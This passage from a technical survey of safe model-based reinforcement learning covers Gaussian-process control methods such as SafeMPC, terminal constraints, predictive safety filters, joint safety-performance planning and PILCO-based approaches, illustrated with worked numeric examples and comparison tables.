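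The car simulation in the 2025 paper illustrates this trade-off. The unknown part of the dynamics was how heading and steering angle determine the car's movement, and the GP had 45 noise-free measurements of it. Prajapat and colleagues computed the predicted sets for a lane-change test over 51 steps of 60 ms at δ = 0.01, using N = 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples. The sets became narrower as N increased, and with enough samples they fitted within the track. Beyond a certain number, more samples reduced ε only slightly. SafeMPC's ellipsoids grew so fast over the first 14 steps that the team could not compute them for longer plans.

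In this example the weighted distance gave L = 1.0016, so an error made at every step adds up to about 53 times its size by the end of the plan. With L = 1.3, the factor would be about two million. The simulation had almost no random disturbance, with a bound of one millionth. A realistic disturbance would widen the balls, and drawing more samples would not narrow them. The inputs were fixed in advance and had been optimised with the true dynamics, so the result is evidence about the predicted sets, not about a controller that plans with 20 million functions.

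A pendulum simulation tested the complete controller. With 36 measurements, ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, the formula required only 70 samples. The controller brought the pendulum upright and kept its angular velocity within the limit. Seventy samples are enough only if each has about a 9% chance of lying within 0.002 of the true function everywhere. The GP's uncertainty about the function was therefore already very small, which is easier to achieve with only two inputs, as in this test.

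Both simulations estimated the probability behind φ(ε) by counting how many random functions stayed close to the GP mean. This estimate is unreliable when few functions stay close, so in practice the guarantee also depends on the estimate's accuracy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) makes the related objection that sampling is inefficient for assessing rare events when the required level of safety is high. It instead uses Gaussian ellipsoids computed by moment matching, which avoids the large number of samples but reintroduces an approximation whose error is unknown after several steps.

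*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the number of samples its theorem requires a conservative worst-case bound and reports safe behaviour with significantly fewer. In its simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, policies required to satisfy the constraint under every sampled function did so throughout training, whereas those required to satisfy it only under the GP mean violated it. However, the constraint limited only the expected total penalty. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the proven probability then no longer applies, as with a hand-picked β.

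### Choosing between the predictions

The Gaussian recursion remains attractive because it turns an uncertain planning problem into an ordinary one. *Real-Time Online Learning for Model Predictive Control using a Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Approximation* (2026) still uses a linearised covariance and Gaussian safety margins for this reason. A contraction tube works well when the slope of g is small and a feedback controller can stabilise the system throughout the constraint set. Sampling is more useful when random disturbances are small and the main uncertainty is a fixed but unknown function of few inputs. Every guarantee in the table also requires a correct kernel and a valid norm bound B.

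| Prediction | Guarantee | Offline work | Online cost | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | No proven limit on violations over several steps | Fitting the GP | Low: a mean and a covariance matrix per step | Often too low, because it can understate the spread |
| Ellipsoidal | True state in every predicted set with probability 1 − δ | Lipschitz constants and a feedback gain | Moderate: a centre and a shape matrix per step | High, often with exponential growth |
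| Contraction tube | True state in the tube at all times with probability 1 − δ | A contraction metric, which may not exist, and a bound on the slope of g | Low: a planned state and one radius per step | Moderate; the tube stays bounded if ρ exceeds L |
| Sampled functions, 2024 | Only in the limit of infinitely many samples | Fitting the GP | High: N trajectories, with new GP draws in every solver iteration | Very low; the set can be slightly too small |
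| Sampled functions with balls, 2025 | True state in the predicted set with probability 1 − δ, given enough samples | The required N, a Lipschitz constant and a disturbance bound | High to prohibitive, depending on N | Low if ε and the disturbance are small |

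## Keeping a safe way back at every step

Ellipsoids, contraction tubes and sampled functions bound the state only up to the end of the plan, so a safe plan can still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable. A longer plan postpones this problem and usually widens the predicted sets. Koller and colleagues therefore require every plan to end in a state where the system can stay safe without further planning.

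Before the system starts, the designer has to supply a safe set and a backup controller. The safe set is a polytope X_safe inside the allowed states X. Once the state is in X_safe, the backup controller must keep the system within X forever, using only inputs within the limits U. For a car driving slowly near the lane centre, the backup controller could be a linear rule that steers back towards the centre.

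In the 2018 paper on SafeMPC, the backup controller had to keep the state inside X_safe, but in the 2019 paper the state may leave X_safe as long as it stays in X. X_safe can then be a simple shape inside a larger safe region that would be hard to describe.

### The terminal constraint

At each step, SafeMPC looks for T feedback rules of the form u = k + K(x − p) that minimise an objective under two conditions:

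- Every predicted ellipsoid before the last lies in X, and all the inputs lie in U.
- The last ellipsoid lies in X_safe.

The second condition is the terminal constraint. The safety argument does not depend on the objective, so the designer can choose any objective. Koller and colleagues put no limits on the state in their pendulum experiments, and the terminal constraint alone kept the pendulum from falling.

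The terminal constraint limits how far the system can move from the safe set. Suppose a car's safe set allows speeds up to 10 m/s, a plan has five steps, and the GP's band guarantees that full braking removes at least 3.5 m/s per step. After the first input, four steps remain to brake back to 10 m/s, so the car can never exceed 10 + 4 × 3.5 = 24 m/s, even on an empty straight. An eight-step plan would allow 34.5 m/s. If new data showed that full braking removes at least 3.9 m/s per step, the five-step limit would rise to 25.6 m/s.

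### The SafeMPC algorithm

SafeMPC always keeps one complete plan in memory:

1. Before the first step, fill the plan with T copies of the backup controller.
2. Measure the state and try to solve the planning problem.
3. If the solver finds a plan that meets all the conditions, store it in place of the old one.
4. If the solver finds none, delete the rule that the controller has just applied from the old plan and add the backup controller at the end.
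5. Apply the first rule of the stored plan.
6. Add the observed transition to the GP's data and return to step 2.

Suppose T = 3 and the solver finds the plan (a₀, a₁, a₂) at time 0. The controller applies a₀. If the solver fails at time 1, the plan becomes (a₁, a₂, backup) and the controller applies a₁. If the solver keeps failing, the controller applies a₂ and then switches to the backup controller, which runs until the solver finds a new plan. Because a₁ and a₂ are feedback rules, the controller still corrects deviations while it follows an old plan.

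The planning problem is nonlinear, so the solver may miss a plan that exists or run out of time. In either case, the controller continues with the stored plan. Safety requires only that every plan the solver returns satisfies the constraints.

### Why the system stays safe

Koller and colleagues prove that a system that starts in X_safe is δ-safe under this algorithm. They use induction over the time steps, assuming that g lies inside the GP's band wherever the planner evaluates it.

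- At the start, the state is in X_safe, so the backup controller alone would keep the system safe.
- If the solver finds a new plan, the true state stays inside the predicted ellipsoids. These lie in X, and the last one lies in X_safe. The next state is therefore allowed, and the rest of the plan leads to the safe set.
- If the solver finds no plan, the rest of the old plan still leads to the safe set, so the controller can apply its next rule.
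- If the old plan runs out, the state is in X_safe and the backup controller takes over.

One of these cases applies at every step, so the system satisfies the constraints for all time unless g leaves the band, which happens with probability at most δ.

This argument still holds when the model learns online. The planner checked the old plan against every function in the band at the time, and the true g was one of them. New data change the band but not g, so the old plan remains safe. The controller may also delay model updates, for example until the end of each lap, provided that β covers all the predictions it makes in between.

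### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires deterministic dynamics. A random gust of wind could push a drone out of its predicted ellipsoid even if the GP were exactly right. If the gusts have a known maximum strength, a designer could enlarge the ellipsoids and choose a safe set that withstands them. Gaussian gusts have no maximum strength, so one too strong for any controller will eventually occur. Koller and colleagues consider only deterministic systems because safe sets and backup controllers are difficult to design for random transitions.

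The controller also needs the exact current state when it plans, although the GP can be trained on noisy measurements. The paper suggests two ways to relax this requirement. If the measurement error has a known limit, the first predicted set can include every state compatible with the measurement. Otherwise, the designer can bound the probability that an ellipsoid around each measurement contains the true state at all time steps. Both options enlarge every later set, and the feedback rules would also have to tolerate the measurement error.

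The third assumption is that the backup controller works everywhere in X_safe. If it fails somewhere in that set, the algorithm has no other fallback, and δ does not include this risk.

### Why the next plan may not exist

A planning problem is recursively feasible if having a solution now guarantees one at every later step. SafeMPC does not have this property. Once the controller has applied the first rule, the old plan covers only T − 1 of the T steps that a new plan needs. The backup controller is the natural choice for the missing step, but the planner would have to verify that this controller keeps a whole ellipsoid of states inside X_safe. This check can fail because the 2019 assumption allows the state to leave X_safe for a while. Even if every true state stays inside X_safe, the predicted ellipsoid may extend outside it.

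As an example, the system x(t+1) = 1.2x + u + g has a safe set from −0.3 to 0.3 and the backup controller u = −0.3x. If the true error is g = −0.05x, every deviation shrinks by 15% per step. But if the planner has only the bounds from the earlier example, a band of 0.04 and a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, it predicts that an interval filling the safe set will have a half-width of 0.341 at the next step. The predicted interval therefore extends outside the safe set, although no true state leaves it.

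SafeMPC performs worse in such cases but remains safe. A car that follows an old plan slows down and steers towards the lane centre, whatever its task. Such cases are more serious for a controller without a stored fallback, which has no verified input to apply when its planning problem has no solution.

### How new data can invalidate a plan

Learning during operation can also make the planning problem infeasible. A new measurement narrows the GP's uncertainty band, but it also moves the mean. Suppose the band at some input runs from −0.30 to 0.30. A measurement then moves the mean to 0.20 and halves the band's width, so the band now runs from 0.05 to 0.35. The true value may well lie in both bands, but the new one includes values above 0.30 that the old one excluded. A plan that only just satisfied the constraints before may therefore violate them now.

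### Accepting an update only if the cost does not rise

In *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019) screen new data before using them. Their controller plans with the GP mean alone and adds a weighted penalty on the last predicted state instead of using an error band or a terminal constraint.

This penalty can replace the terminal constraint. A simple controller works in a region around the target. Any plan that stays outside this region has a total cost of at least some threshold, because each step outside has a minimum cost and the final penalty is also large there. If the best plan's cost is below that threshold, the plan must reach the region. A larger weight on the penalty makes this argument hold for more starting states.

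The stability proof requires the optimal cost to fall at every step. With a fixed and correct model, it falls by at least the cost of the step just taken. If the optimal cost is 20 and the step's cost is 3, the next optimal cost is at most 17. A model update could cancel this decrease, so the controller recomputes the optimal cost at the same state with the new measurement included and accepts the measurement only if the cost does not rise.

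Maiworm and colleagues prove that the system converges to the target if the model's predictions are correct. For imperfect predictions, they prove input-to-state stability, which means that

distance from the target at step t ≤ (a term that fades with t) + (a term that grows with the largest prediction error).

This result holds only if the errors are small enough and the system starts in a "robust feasible set". According to the paper, designers generally cannot compute this set and have to estimate it by simulation. With hard constraints, a solution to the first planning problem therefore does not guarantee that later problems will have one. However, the method does not need β or the norm bound B.

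The test case was a simulated chemical reactor that had to move to a new concentration, with measurement noise and occasional outliers. All the runs with the check were very similar, while several without it converged more slowly and some had not converged by the end. Ordinary noise caused this even without outliers. Some runs without the check did better than those with it, so the check also rejects useful data.

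The check is biased towards measurements that lower the cost. If a measurement shows that a car's brakes are weaker than the model assumed, including it makes the model more accurate but often raises the cost, in which case the controller rejects the measurement. This is a serious drawback where safety depends on the model.

In the reactor simulations, adding measurements during the run greatly improved control when the initial data covered only the region around the target, but made almost no difference when the data also covered the start. A GP limited to 40 points, which replaced its oldest point with each new one, settled at the target almost as quickly as one that kept every point.

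### Intersecting the bands and mixing the means

In *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, Dubied and colleagues keep the problem feasible without having to reject data. Their controller keeps earlier GPs and allows only values of g that lie in all their bands. In the example above, this intersection runs from 0.05 to 0.30, and adding another band cannot widen it.

The planner also needs a single predicted value of g to compute the centre of its tube. Always using the newest mean would make the old planned trajectory inconsistent with the model, so Dubied and colleagues let the optimiser choose a weighted sum of the GP means. The error bound is the distance from this prediction to the farther end of the intersection.

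| Predicted value of g | Error bound |
|---|---|
| Old mean, 0 | 0.30 |
| New mean, 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mixture, 0.175 | 0.125 |

If the optimiser puts all the weight on the old mean, the error bound is no larger than before, so the old plan remains valid. It can also choose other weights to find a narrower tube or a plan with a lower objective value.

Recursive feasibility also depends on how a plan starts and ends. The planner may start the tube at the state predicted by the previous plan instead of the measured state, as long as the tube contains the measured state. In the simplest design, each plan ends at a steady state where the tube can stay without violating a constraint. In the earlier tube example, the radius followed ds/dt = −0.8s + 0.12, so it moves toward 0.15 over time. If the constraints allow a radius of up to 0.4 at the steady state, a plan may end there with any radius up to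 0.4. At the next step, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add a period of waiting at the steady state, with the contraction feedback acting as the backup controller.

If the first problem has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − δ every later problem has one too, and the system always satisfies the constraints. The planned trajectory converges to the target, while the true state converges to a neighbourhood whose size depends on the radius of the tube.

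Dubied and colleagues measured the benefit of online updates on their simulated quadrotor. With them, the quadrotor reached the terminal set 6% faster and had a 9% lower tracking cost than with the initial GP alone. It arrived at step 31, about two steps (0.3 s) sooner. Each solver iteration took 89.1 ms instead of 51.2 ms, mostly because the planner had to evaluate several GPs.

This is a modest gain from a single simulated flight. The solver also used soft constraints, which it can violate at a penalty, so that its intermediate problems always had a solution. The flight therefore does not directly test recursive feasibility.

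To save computation, the controller drops an old GP when the latest plan gives it no weight and its band does not limit the intersection. The number of GPs never reached the limit of ten. The error bound requires each new GP to include all the data of the previous ones, so the controller cannot discard old measurements. Once a GP reaches 200 points, the implementation stops updating, which preserves the guarantee but ends learning.

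### Learning by discarding sampled functions

Prajapat and colleagues avoid shifting bands by never retraining the GP. Their 2025 controller learns only by discarding sampled functions, so for every function that remains, the new prediction lies within a known distance of the old one. The planner leaves at least that much extra room at each step, so the rest of the old plan still satisfies the constraints for all remaining functions. A terminal set that suits every sampled function provides the last step needed to complete the plan.

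The planning problem is then recursively feasible with probability at least 1 − δ. Under further conditions on the cost, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target that shrinks as the disturbance bound and ε decrease. The drawback is that learning can only select among the initial samples, however long the system runs.

### Where safe sets come from

A common starting point is a linear-quadratic regulator. The designer approximates the dynamics near a resting point with a linear model and computes the linear feedback that minimises a quadratic cost for that model. This feedback also brings the nonlinear system back to rest from a set of states called the region of attraction. A safe set can be any part of that region from which the system returns without violating the constraints.

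Designers often find such a set using a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, and which decreases at every step under the controller. If V decreases throughout the set where V ≤ c, the state cannot leave that set. When the dynamics are uncertain, V has to decrease for every function that g might be.

For their pendulum, Prajapat and colleagues drew 100 functions from the GP, linearised the dynamics of each around the upright position, and found one linear controller and one quadratic Lyapunov function that worked for all of them. This method accounts for the GP's uncertainty and does not require the true system. Maiworm and colleagues linearised only the GP mean at the target, which is simpler but ignores the uncertainty.

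More data can enlarge a safe set. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.2x + u + g again, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 as the constraint and u = −0.7x as the backup controller. If the GP mean is zero, the next state's magnitude is at most 0.5|x| + βσ. Suppose βσ is 0.04 for |x| up to 0.3 and 0.8 beyond that. The interval from −0.3 to 0.3 is then safe, and the designer cannot verify a larger one. If measurements out to |x| = 0.6 reduce βσ to 0.04 over that whole range, the interval from −0.6 to 0.6 becomes a safe set.

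SafeMPC can collect such measurements because its plans leave the safe set and return. It keeps the safe set X_safe fixed, but the region that the controller can visit still grows because narrower ellipsoids allow longer excursions. Koller and colleagues cite work by Rosolia and Borrelli that uses recorded data to enlarge the safe set itself for uncertain linear systems. Maiworm and colleagues mention a method by Berkenkamp and colleagues that learns the region of attraction of a given system.

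The SafeMPC experiments do not test this part of the design, because Koller and colleagues computed their backup controllers from the true dynamics of the pendulum and the cart-pole. For the pendulum, the safe set was a polytope inside the true region of attraction, but the prior model for planning had too little mass and no friction. The experiments therefore show how SafeMPC performs with a correct safe set, but not whether a designer without the true model could find one.

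A modest model error can make a backup controller useless. Suppose a designer believes that deviations grow by 10% per step without control, and chooses u = −0.15x to make them shrink by 5%. If they actually grow by 20% without control, they still grow by 5% per step under this controller, and no interval around zero is safe. Designing the backup controller for every function in the GP's band would avoid this mistake. But the resulting safe set would probably be smaller, so SafeMPC would have to plan more cautiously to return to it.

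## Adding a reward to the safe controller

SafeMPC's safety proof holds for any objective, so a designer could put the reward into the planning problem. Koller and colleagues describe a version in which the planner minimises the discounted sum of a cost c, the negative of a reward, over the centres of the predicted ellipsoids. This can be enough for holding a set point, because the best move is usually straight towards it. Maximising a long-run reward often requires accepting less reward at first, as when a racing driver brakes early to leave a corner faster, and the safety plan is a poor guide to whether this will increase the total.

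The safety plan is poorly suited to optimizing reward. Its worst-case ellipsoids give no information about which states are likely, so the planner cannot compute an expected cost from them. The plan is also too short. An emergency stop takes only a few steps, whereas steering before a turn affects the speed after it, many steps later. Extending the plan would widen its ellipsoids.

The terminal constraint adds a bias, because every safety plan ends with a return to the safe set. The car in the earlier example must be able to brake to 10 m/s within its five-step plan. When it is at its top speed of 24 m/s, the planned speeds are 24, 20.5, 17, 13.5 and 10 m/s, which average 17 m/s. But the car replans at every step and may hold 24 m/s along the whole straight. A planner that uses the safety plan to predict how the car will actually drive therefore undervalues driving fast.

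### Filtering the learner's actions

A simple remedy is to let a separate learner pursue the reward and check each of its actions before the machine carries it out. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call their version a predictive safety filter. At each step the learner proposes an input u_L, and the filter looks for a sequence of inputs v₀, v₁, … that minimises

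‖u_L − v₀‖

while leading the predicted state to a safe set within the constraints. If u_L can be the first input of such a plan, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the machine receives the nearest input that can. If the filter finds no plan of full length, it searches for a shorter one and finally hands over to a backup controller, much as SafeMPC does.

The filter predicts a single trajectory with the mean model, without ellipsoids, and covers the model error with safety margins that grow along the plan. At predicted step i, the margin is the fraction

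η (1 + √ρ + … + √ρ^(i−1))

of each limit. Here η is the margin at the first step, and ρ < 1 is the factor by which some feedback controller could shrink a squared distance between two trajectories in one step. The designer needs to know that such a controller exists, but the filter never uses it. The filter also rejects plans through states where the model is too uncertain. SafeMPC may cross such states as long as its ellipsoids still fit within the constraints.

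Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every η there is a small enough model error for which the system satisfies its constraints at all times with the chosen probability, provided that the first planning problem has a solution. The theorem does not specify how small the error must be, so they suggest reducing the permitted error until every simulated run satisfies the constraints. The probability in the theorem therefore applies only if those simulations found a small enough value.

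The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) without passing 185° or falling below −60°. The model was a Bayesian linear regression on nine polynomial terms instead of a GP, and the learner was a simple random policy search. With η = 0.02, ρ = 0.99 and a 20-step plan, the margin grew from 2% to 38%, which shrank the safe set from ±30° to about ±19°. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of data, the pendulum reached the top without having violated a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

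A filter works with any learner, including a human student driver or a neural network whose behaviour nobody can analyse. Once an assessor has examined the filter, engineers can replace the learner or change the task without repeating the safety argument. Staying safe is usually easier than acting optimally, so the filter can be simpler than the learner.

The safety argument still depends on the filter's model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even small deviations from the assumptions can leave the filter without a solution. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

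### How the nearest safe action can be a bad one

Koller and colleagues object that the learner and the filter are detached from each other, so the learner may keep pushing against the constraints. They illustrate the problem with a system whose state is an integer and whose dynamics are known exactly:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) equal to −1, 0 or 1.

State −1 has a cost of −2, state 1 has a cost of −1, and all other states have a cost of 0. Negative costs are rewards, so −1 is the best state and 1 is the second best. However, only 0 and the positive integers are allowed, and all of them are safe.

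From state 0, a learner that ignores the constraint proposes u = −1. The safe inputs are 0 and 1, and the filter picks 0 because it is closer to the proposal. The state does not change, so the learner repeats its proposal and the system stays at 0 forever. A planner that compared the future rewards of the safe inputs would choose u = 1 and collect a reward of 1 at every later step.

The filter fails because similar inputs do not necessarily perform similarly. A driver who wants to pass an obstacle on the left, where there is no room, gains little from a filter that steers slightly less to the left. Passing on the right may be the best safe choice, even though it is the farthest from what the driver proposed.

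A learner can avoid this by proposing several actions. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) describes the learner's output as a mixture of Gaussians, and the filter looks for a safe trajectory that has a high likelihood under the mixture. On the integer line, suppose the learner gives −1 a weight of 70% and 1 a weight of 30%, with a narrow Gaussian around each. The input 0 lies between the peaks and has a low likelihood, so the filter would choose 1. In parking simulations, this filter reached the goal more often than one that considered only the most likely action. The filter still depends on the learner to include a good safe option.

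### Planning for safety and reward together

Koller and colleagues instead plan two trajectories in one optimisation. The safety trajectory has T steps and consists of the ellipsoids of SafeMPC. The performance trajectory has H steps, usually more than T, and consists of approximate Gaussian predictions X(0), …, X(H). The planner chooses both input sequences to minimise

E[ c(X(0), u_perf(0)) + γ c(X(1), u_perf(1)) + … + γ^(H−1) c(X(H−1), u_perf(H−1)) ]

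subject to these conditions:

- The safety trajectory and its inputs satisfy the constraints, and the last ellipsoid lies in X_safe.
- The performance trajectory follows the Gaussian prediction model.
- The first r inputs of the two trajectories are equal, with r at least 1.

The controller applies the first input, which the performance and safety trajectories share. This input has the lowest predicted long-run cost among those after which the system can still return to safety. For a race car, the performance trajectory might go through the next corner while the safety trajectory brakes before it.

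This arrangement suits the Gaussian recursion, which takes little computation but can understate the spread of states. An error in the performance trajectory may lead to a poor choice of input, but it cannot make an unsafe input pass the safety check. The controller stays δ-safe by the same argument as SafeMPC, though the proof does not guarantee anything about the reward.

For tasks that repeat, the controller learns in episodes:

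1. Reset the system to a state inside X_safe.
2. Run SafeMPC with the joint planning problem for a fixed number of steps, keeping the GP unchanged.
3. Add the data from the episode to the GP and start again.

Whenever model updates are delayed, β has to cover every prediction made between updates. With a four-step safety plan and 50 steps per episode, the final plans alone use 200 predictions. In simulated cart-pole tests, the combined controller never crashed, whereas a controller with only the performance trajectory and probabilistic constraints often did.

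### Why joint planning can also get stuck

The joint problem as printed puts no state constraints on the performance trajectory after the shared inputs. On the integer line, the filter's failure therefore returns with a longer planning horizon. The table compares two performance plans from state 0, with r = 1 and γ = 0.9. It counts the costs of the predicted states, with no discount on the first.

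| Predicted states | Move to 1 and stay | Wait at 0, then move to −1 and stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| 3 | −2.71 | −3.42 |

With one or two predicted states, the planner moves to 1, as intended. With three, it plans to wait at 0 and then enter the forbidden state −1. The first input of this plan, 0, is safe, so the safety trajectory does not rule it out. At the next step, the planner solves the same problem and waits again. A car could similarly keep heading for a shortcut through a wall until the safety trajectory forces it to turn away.

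Also constraining the performance trajectory solves the problem. In the example, waiting first would then yield at best −1.71, so the planner would move to 1. For an uncertain system, these constraints could be the probabilistic ones from cautious MPC, which would not need to provide a strict guarantee because the safety trajectory already does. Increasing r also helps, but it ties the performance trajectory more closely to a plan that has to return to the safe set.

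### Training the learner with the filter in place

The integer-line example assumes that the learner doesn't account for the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. For a learner trained this way on the integer line, choosing −1 leaves it at 0 with no reward, while choosing 1 earns a reward of 1. An ordinary RL algorithm that tries both actions will learn to choose 1 without being given the constraint.

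For this to work, the learner's data must pair each outcome with the action the learner proposed, while the GP's data must pair it with the action the machine carried out. If the learner plans with the GP but has no model of the filter, it can keep proposing −1 no matter how much data it collects.

Oh and colleagues prove a general version for a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can remain safe. Under such a filter, any RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one. A policy within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best return any safe policy could achieve, so the filter does not reduce long-run performance relative to other safe policies.

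A GP-based filter does not meet these conditions. It also blocks safe actions that it cannot yet verify, so the learner can at best become optimal among the actions that remain. If the filter's short plan limits a car to 24 m/s, training cannot produce a faster lap than that limit allows. The theorem also assumes a fixed filter, but a GP-based filter changes whenever it receives new data.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated driving tasks. One filter ran the simulator forward to check that a fallback policy could still bring the vehicle to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task, and the final policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter. On the task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, learning was considerably faster because the learner wasted no time on crashes. This filter checked actions in the simulator itself, so the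 experiment does not cover the model errors that a GP has to bound. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied the same approach in simulation and on a real Crazyflie drone. They report that adding a filter only after training often degrades performance, and that a learner trained with the filter can learn to account for it. One symptom they examined is chattering, in which the learner and the filter repeatedly push the input in different directions.

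Newer work replaces the GP or the online optimisation to handle larger systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applies predictive filters to neural-network models. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the filter itself. Its algorithm fits a dynamics model, trains a filter policy in simulations with that model until the filter passes an evaluation, and only then trains the control policy with the filter in place. The safety of a learned filter depends on how well the model and the evaluation represent the real system.

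### A cost that makes uncertainty attractive

A learner also has to visit states where it can discover better behaviour. Koller and colleagues encourage this through the choice of cost. For a target state x_g, they use the saturating cost

c(x) = 1 − exp(−½ (x − x_g)ᵀ W (x − x_g)),

which comes from earlier work on GP-based policy search. The matrix W sets how quickly the cost rises. Near the target, the cost behaves like a squared distance, but far away it levels off at 1.

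With one state component and W = 1/w², a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation s and a mean at distance d from the target has the expected cost

1 − (w / √(w² + s²)) · exp(−d² / (2(w² + s²))).

For w = 1, this gives the following values:

| Standard deviation s | Mean 3 units from the target | Mean at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

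Far from the target, uncertainty lowers the expected cost, because the cost can hardly rise if the state turns out to be even farther away but falls sharply if it turns out to be close. At the target, uncertainty can only raise the expected cost. Minimising the expected cost therefore favours uncertain outcomes when the predicted state is more than w from the target and precise ones when it is closer. An expected squared distance, by contrast, equals d² + s², so it penalises uncertainty everywhere.

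In the joint planning problem, this preference acts only on the performance trajectory. The safety trajectory must still return to the safe set under the worst model error, which limits how much uncertainty the first input can bring. The saturating cost is a heuristic because it favours any uncertainty that might bring the state closer to the target, whether or not a measurement there would improve the policy. When the target is very far away, the cost is close to 1 for every plan and can fail to guide the learner.

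### Limiting the risk of a plan or policy

Another group of methods limits the GP's predicted probability of a constraint violation, without a worst-case safety plan. Many of them build on PILCO, which *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes. PILCO fits a GP to the dynamics, predicts a whole episode by moment matching and adjusts a policy's parameters to reduce the expected cost. It then runs the policy on the real system, adds the new data and repeats. It needs very little data but cannot handle state constraints.

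Kamthe and Deisenroth (2017), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Model Predictive Control*, replace the policy with MPC. They treat the mean and covariance of the prediction as one enlarged state. For a cart-pole with four state components, the enlarged state contains four means and ten distinct variances and covariances. Moment matching determines the next enlarged state exactly from the current one and the input, so the planning problem is deterministic. This lets them apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions every optimal plan must satisfy. A plan that meets these conditions may be only locally optimal, and the conditions provide no guarantee for the real system because they apply to the approximate GP predictions.

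The controller adds each new transition to the GP immediately. On a simulated double pendulum without state constraints, it reached a 90% success rate after six trials (18 seconds of experience), whereas PILCO needed ten trials. A version that ignored the GP's variance failed on this task, apparently because it did not explore enough.

Kamthe and Deisenroth then added state constraints: a wall on the cart-pole's track near the target and a blocked range of angles for the double pendulum. Their planner required each predicted state to satisfy the constraint with at least 95% probability. The table shows how many of 100 trials violated the constraint.

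| Method | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| PILCO | 16 | 23 |
| GP-based MPC, constraint on the mean only | 21 | 26 |
| GP-based MPC, 95% constraint | 3 | 11 |

Accounting for the variance clearly helped. The 95% limit applied to each step, not to a whole trial, so neither the 11 violations nor the three on the cart-pole show whether it was met. Even a few violations during learning may be unacceptable on a real machine.

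*Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models* (2017) keeps PILCO's policy search and estimates the risk of each new policy before the system runs it. *Safe Model Based Policy Search* (Polymenakos, 2020) develops this into an algorithm called SafePILCO. Its objective combines the expected reward with a weighted safety term. If the predicted probability of staying within the constraints is too low, the algorithm does not run the policy on the system. It raises the weight on safety and searches again. It can also lower the weight when safety no longer limits the search.

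One test simulated two cars approaching a junction, with a required safety probability of 90%. In one training run, the first five policies failed the check and later ones passed. In another, which Polymenakos describes as uncommon, no policy had passed after 20 attempts. The cars never drove in that run, so there were no collisions but also no new data. SafeMPC has an advantage here because its backup controller lets it keep operating and measuring.

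SafePILCO's check relies on the GP's own variance and does not bound the difference between the GP and the true system. It also cannot cover the random actions used to collect the first data. The thesis addresses the errors of moment matching with formal bounds on predictions several steps ahead. In one nonlinear example, trajectories that started too far from zero failed to return to it. Moment matching did not predict these trajectories, while the new bounds widened as the initial uncertainty grew. These bounds require more computation, and they hold for the real system only if the GP describes it correctly.

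### Learning which controller settings are safe

In *Learning safety in model-based reinforcement learning using MPC and Gaussian processes* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2023), an MPC controller drives the system and an RL algorithm tunes the controller's parameters θ, such as the strength of gravity in the model or the margin to each constraint. The GPs predict whether a given θ will be safe, rather than modelling the dynamics.

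After each episode, the algorithm records the largest value z(θ) that each constraint function reached. A positive value means that the controller violated the constraint. One GP per constraint learns z from the earlier episodes, and the next parameters have to satisfy

μ(θ) + q σ(θ) ≤ 0,

where q is 1.28 for a required probability of 90%. If the GP predicts that a drone will stay 0.3 m below its altitude limit with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the left side is −0.04 and the update is acceptable. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m it is 0.08, and the algorithm has to choose other parameters.

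This makes the learning problem much smaller. In the test on a simulated quadrotor flying through wind, the dynamics had ten state components and three inputs, but the GPs took only three parameters as input. However, each episode yields only one data point per constraint. The method also assumes that θ alone determines whether an episode is safe, so the task has to repeat with the same start and target.

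The algorithm has no safety guarantee and learns partly from its own violations. If no update meets the required probability of safety, the algorithm lowers that probability until one does. Below 50%, q becomes negative, and the condition can then accept parameters that the GP predicts to be unsafe, especially when the prediction is uncertain. Airaldi and colleagues acknowledge that lowering the probability trades safety for feasibility, and they suggest supplying prior data or a known safe setting as a backup.

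The controller started with errors of about 20% in eight model parameters, and the learner could adjust two of them and the constraint margin. The GP constraints reduced unsafe episodes by 57% over 50 episodes, averaged across 100 simulations, compared with the same learner without them. Adding five data points from earlier simulations raised the reduction to 64%. Learning was also faster, and the final cost was about 20% above that of a controller with a perfect model. The method therefore suits systems that can tolerate some violations during tuning, or tuning in a simulator before deployment. Where a single violation is unacceptable, the tuned controller would still need a separate safety check.

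## Tests on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart-pole in their 2019 paper. In the pendulum test, the controller only had to learn the dynamics without letting the pendulum fall. In the cart-pole test, it had to drive a cart to a target while balancing a pole on it. In both tests they fixed β at 2 and limited the GP to the 150 most informative data points.

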